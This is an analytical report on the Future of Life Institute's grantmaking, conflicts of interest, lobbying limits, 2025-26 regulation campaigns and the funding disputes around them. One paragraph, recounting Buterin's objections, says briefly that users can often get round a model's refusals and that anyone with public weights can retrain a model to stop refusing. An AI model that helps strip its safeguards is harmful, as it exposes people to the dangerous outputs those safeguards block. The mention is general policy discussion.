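FLI said it had originally classed the newspaper as "right-of-center with an establishment-critical slant". It blamed the newspaper for playing down its own extremism, and said people use labels like "extremist" so loosely that it had not known which accusations to believe. This excuse is weak because Tegmark is Swedish and his brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper, so FLI was better placed than most foreign funders to find out. FLI denied nepotism, saying that Shapiro wrote without pay and that the proposal included no money for him.

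The checks stopped the grant, but only after FLI had promised it. FLI said it would now ask unfamiliar organisations for more information about their staff and history before moving to later stages, and would add more internal review and, in some cases, outside review. Its grantmaking page now says it does not fund anyone who engages in or incites violence.

### Grants to a charity that Tegmark runs

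The Improve the News Foundation runs a news website that aims to show readers how coverage of the same story differs. Tegmark is president of both the foundation and FLI, according to Improve the News' *Max Tegmark*. Kindora lists three FLI grants to the foundation: $3.25 million for "improved truth-finding tools", and $2.95 million and $2.1 million to improve the "informational ecosystem". They total $8.3 million, more than FLI awarded in the whole 2015 round and almost as much as all 16 institutional grants of 2023.

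Kindora's dates are unreliable, but FLI probably made all three grants between 2021 and 2023. Grantable, another aggregator, counts $6.3 million of grants on the 2024 return. Three other grants from that year total $4.7 million, and the remaining $1.6 million or so is less than the smallest payment to Improve the News.

The grants fit the programme that FLI announced in 2021, which included reducing the harm from media bias, and Tegmark's position isn't evidence that he gained personally. But the sums are large, and there is no public sign that Improve the News had to compete for them or that outside experts compared its plans with other uses of the money.

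The Future of Life Institute (FLI) links on its finances page to a *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) that its board adopted. The policy dates from 24 February 2024, probably after all three grants, and it is unclear what rules applied before then. A director with a possible conflict must disclose it, answer questions and leave before the other directors decide whether the conflict is real. If it is, the director must also stay out of the vote on the transaction. The remaining directors then consider whether the transaction is fair, serves FLI's interests and is the best one FLI could reasonably get.

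However, a director's position at a partner organisation does not by itself create a conflict of interest when the two organisations develop a project together. A separate policy covers these joint projects, which might include a grant to Improve the News.

The policy also depends on having enough independent directors. Aguirre, Tallinn and Krakovna would decide on Improve the News if Tegmark and his wife both stood aside. For a payment to Lightcone, going by its 2022 board, only Krakovna would be left to decide.

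FLI's 2022 return reported transactions with insiders, according to ProPublica. These may have been unrelated to Improve the News, since FLI also paid Chita-Tegmark $91,827 that year.

### Aguirre's decisions and statements

Tegmark again represented the programme publicly. He was the press contact for the 2021 announcement, and that October he discussed the grants on the Future of Life Institute's podcast with Andrea Berman and Daniel Filan, two members of the grants team.

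Aguirre's clearest statements are in the letters he and Tegmark signed in the annual reports. In the 2023 letter, they described the Buterin fellowship as "expanded". The total number of fellows had grown, but FLI had chosen only three new PhD fellows that year, down from eight. In the 2024 letter, they wrote that the fellowship "continues to build the technical AI safety field" and praised the grants on global development and AI institutions.

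No public document shows that Aguirre chose a particular fellow or grantee. He didn't sign the letter to Nya Dagbladet. FLI said it responded slowly to the story partly because its secretary had been abroad for two weeks, and Aguirre held that post in 2022. He was executive director by the end of that year, so he shared responsibility for fixing the vetting process. He had no known post at Improve the News, which made him one of the few board members who could have challenged grants to it, but there is no public record of how he voted.

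## Paying for policy influence and answering critics

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $5.4 million on its own programmes (everything except grants and administration) in 2023, according to accounts it filed in Germany. In 2025 it spent $17.6 million on them, slightly more than the $17.4 million ProPublica gives for all of FLI's spending in 2024. Media and outreach alone cost more in 2025 than all of FLI's own programmes did in 2023.

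### What the $46.2 million paid for

The Future of Life Institute divides its 2025 spending into six categories.

| Category | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 26.7 | 58% |
| Contracts and professional fees | 6.5 | 14% |
| Media and outreach | 5.8 | 13% |
| Staff | 5.0 | 11% |
| Events and travel | 1.7 | 4% |
| Office and other costs | 0.5 | 1% |

None of these figures measures policy spending, because a grant can pay for a laboratory experiment or an advocacy campaign, and the staff budget covers both lobbyists and the people who run the fellowships. The Future of Life Institute's audited accounts split the $6.5 million into $4.4 million for legal and professional services, $2.0 million for contracts and awards, and about $90,000 for accounting. Lobbyists' fees probably fall in the first category, along with ordinary legal work. FLI also paid one of its directors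 $333,185 in consulting fees, listed in the audit only as "various services".

The $17.6 million also paid for research, the podcast and other educational work, so FLI itself spent at most that much on policy influence, excluding overheads. Grants to advocacy groups would be additional.

### What a charity may spend on politics

US tax law defines lobbying more narrowly than most people would. A charity lobbies directly when it gives lawmakers its view on specific legislation. It does "grassroots" lobbying when it gives the public its view on such legislation and urges people to act, for example by calling their senator. An advertisement saying that AI needs safety rules usually counts as neither. A stricter test applies to mass-media advertising in the two weeks before a vote on a widely publicised bill.

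Lobbying cannot legally be a substantial part of a charity's work, but "substantial" is vague. Most charities can instead choose a fixed limit and report their lobbying on a separate part of the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024). The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of charitable spending and lower percentages above that, up to a maximum of $1 million, which a charity reaches once it spends $17 million a year. It is unclear whether FLI has chosen this system. Under it, FLI's limit for 2025 would have been $1 million, including at most $250,000 for grassroots lobbying, though charities under common control may have to share one limit.

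A charity may never support or oppose a candidate, or give money to a campaign or a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It may still publish neutral information for voters.

FLI has declared little spending on lobbying. In the United States it has hired the law firm Dentons, whose filings for FLI total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, a website that compiles them. In the European Union FLI declared €446,619 for 2024 alone, according to Longterm Wiki. The European figure includes staff salaries as well as fees to a Dentons company, so the two aren't directly comparable. FLI has sought more federal money for AI safety research and a stronger version of the US government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

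### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost everything. The ban would last until the public strongly supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. FLI's accounts don't show how much the statement cost.

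The cost of the next large campaign is clearer. On 9 February 2026, FLI launched Protect What's Human, a series of advertisements in favour of regulating AI. The campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, reported that the state's share was $1.2 million. At its full budget, the campaign would cost more than the 2015 grant round.

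The advertisements praise people who build, teach and care for others, and say that a machine can't take pride in a day's work. The passage FLI quoted from them doesn't mention extinction or any particular bill. If the advertisements also didn't ask viewers to contact lawmakers about a bill, their cost wouldn't count as grassroots lobbying. A charity with a grassroots lobbying limit of $250,000 could then legally plan to spend 32 times that amount on a campaign for regulation.

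FLI's announcement came closer to the limits of the rule on elections. In it, FLI complained that industry groups were trying to elect "Silicon Valley-anointed candidates" and promised to show where policymakers disagreed with their constituents. A charity can do this legally, but the risk of breaking the rule rises in an election year if the charity appears to judge in its advertisements whether a candidate deserves office. There is no evidence that FLI did so.

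FLI has also built a coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, among others. FLI says more than 650 people attended a one-day assembly in Washington based on the declaration. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI.

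Future of Life Action and Research, a related body with Aguirre on its board, may have more freedom to act politically. It owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs at the end of 2025. If it is a social welfare organisation under US law, it can lobby without a fixed limit and do some election work, but its status and spending are unclear. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October, but she didn't name FLI or any of its related charities among them.

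### Buterin's objections

In March 2026 Buterin wrote that FLI had abandoned the broad plan it had shown him. It had turned to large-scale political and cultural action to counter lobbying by the AI industry, according to TodayOnChain, a cryptocurrency news site that summarized CoinDesk's report. Buterin feared that political action backed by so much money could lead to "authoritarian and fragile" results.

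Buterin also objected on technical grounds, fearing that FLI's approach would lead to calls to ban open-source AI. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often find ways round the refusals. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, anyone with enough skill can retrain it to stop refusing. A government that relied on such safeguards would therefore have a reason to forbid the release of weights.

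Buterin is right that FLI's spending has shifted from technical research towards campaigns and outreach. He is less clearly right that FLI abandoned a broad plan. FLI funded research on nuclear war after 2021, and its recent grants to churches and film-makers are also broad, though probably not in the way he had in mind.

The AI industry's own campaign somewhat supports his worry about fragility. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, reported that the network planned to spend $100 million supporting candidates friendly to AI and opposing those it thought were holding the industry back. The network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New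 York. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. FLI's campaign is on the more popular side of the issue, so it may not suffer the same backlash.

Aguirre had made his case for campaigning a month before Buterin's criticism, when FLI launched Protect What's Human. He said that AI was already eliminating jobs and influencing children, and that it needed safety standards like those for other powerful technologies. He called the campaign "pro-human" rather than "anti-tech". The effects he described are a reason to act quickly, and the industry's election spending is a reason to act on a large scale, but neither addresses Buterin's point about open-source AI. FLI could answer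 it by saying which models, if any, it thinks developers should be free to release, and how regulators would deal with a model whose safeguards someone had removed.

FLI calls Buterin's gift "unconditional", so he has no evident legal claim on how FLI spends the money. He can still complain that FLI described one plan and carried out another. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what FLI told him in 2021, which the accounts can't show. The dispute supports FLI's statement that Buterin has no role in its decisions, but that also means he can't stop FLI from doing something he thinks is dangerous, even though he paid for most of its work.

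### The charge that donors manufacture fear

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology, has spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She argues that a few rich donors, including Buterin and Tallinn, created this network from the top down. In November 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to argue that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Weiss-Blatt put the donors' spending at more than $1 billion at that time, and at $2.879 billion by October 2026.

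Such totals combine spending on AI risk research with spending on advocacy, and her map includes university laboratories, charities and blogs. A grant for testing whether a model can be tricked does little to frighten the public. Adding up every payment would also count the same dollars two or three times, because Lightcone has been paying FLI's own money back to it for grants to others.

FLI's share of the $2.879 billion would depend heavily on how its money is counted. The value FLI first recorded for Buterin's tokens would be 23% of the total, and the roughly $500 million FLI got for them would be 17%. But excluding its 2022 grants, FLI spent only about $102 million from 2021 to 2025, which would be under 4%. If the untraced part of the 2022 grants also reached outside groups, the share would be about 10%.

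Weiss-Blatt's description of a top-down movement fits FLI's finances well. FLI says it has received more than 1,800 donations since its early days, but in 2025 everyone except Lightcone gave a combined $36,821. Sacks's further claim that this kind of money produced the public's fear is much weaker. FLI's media and outreach budget for 2025 came to less than two cents per American. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The two countries differ in media, politics and recent economic growth, so the gap can't show what donors achieved.

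The public's particular worries are a better test, because extinction should rank high among them if money from people worried about it had shaped opinion. But research by the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked extinction last among possible concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Seismic works on AI safety and endorsed FLI's declaration, but it would hardly have wanted this result. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and unemployment.

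This defence has become less useful to FLI since February 2026, because its Protect What's Human campaign is about jobs, children and relationships. FLI now spends millions of dollars encouraging fears people already had, though it didn't invent them, and Sacks made his charge three months before the campaign began. But a charity whose main concern is human extinction is asking for regulation largely on other grounds, and critics can reasonably ask whether it would support rules that protected jobs and children but did little about superintelligence.

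The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, makes a related claim in a report that puts the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at the centre of a network that has given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, including FLI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project has financial ties to an institute run by Trump's former chief of staff. The group's report gives a poor picture of FLI's recent funding, because Coefficient Giving can't have given FLI more than $36,821 directly in 2025.

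People who want lighter regulation have given much larger sums. The amounts below cover different periods, and some of the money raised has not been spent.

| Source of money | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million raised by April 2026 | Lighter regulation |
| Public First Action and affiliates | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 | Stronger safeguards |
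| FLI's Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million planned | Stronger safeguards |

The figure for Leading the Future comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), which also reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026. Public First Action had received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so a few donors dominate both sides.

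The election spending also suggests that money has limited influence on public opinion about AI. Sledge (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026) found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. By then Leading the Future had far more money than FLI's campaign but was still losing the argument, which is hard to explain if public opinion simply follows spending.

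### Questions about Musk

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it. Reuters, citing the EU's register of lobbyists, reported that his foundation was FLI's main funder. Many readers concluded that Musk, who was about to start his own AI company, was using FLI to slow his competitors.

The report was about two years out of date. The Musk Foundation's $4 million was 0.6% of what FLI received in 2021, so the register must have left out Buterin's tokens. FLI's donors gave it a total of $21,898 in 2022 and $4.9 million in 2023. Even if Musk gave all of the 2023 money and had paid his full 2015 pledge, his gifts would total about $19 million, less than 4% of what FLI got from Buterin. FLI is still partly to blame for the confusion if its register entry omitted its largest donor.

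The question came up again in 2025, when OpenAI, during its legal fight with Musk, subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, seeking evidence of his involvement. Some of them called this intimidation. Musk's direct donations to FLI that year can't have exceeded the same $36,821. He could in theory have given through Lightcone, but FLI's own grant accounts for most of what Lightcone owned in 2022. The pay condition on FLI's fellowships also covers Musk's xAI, which is evidence against the idea that FLI works for him.

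FLI says it accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, such as Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Its 2025 accounts are consistent with this, since almost all the income came from Lightcone. FLI also says its staff develop its policy positions, its board checks that they fit its mission, and no donor influences them except Tallinn, who votes as one of five directors.

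But FLI's stated policy applies to donations from companies, with no mention of gifts from their shareholders or investments held by FLI and related charities. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so one of the five people overseeing FLI's positions has had a financial stake in a company those positions affect. Lightcone's securities may well include technology companies that profit from AI. FLI could settle both questions by publishing its directors' investments in AI companies and a list of Lightcone's holdings.
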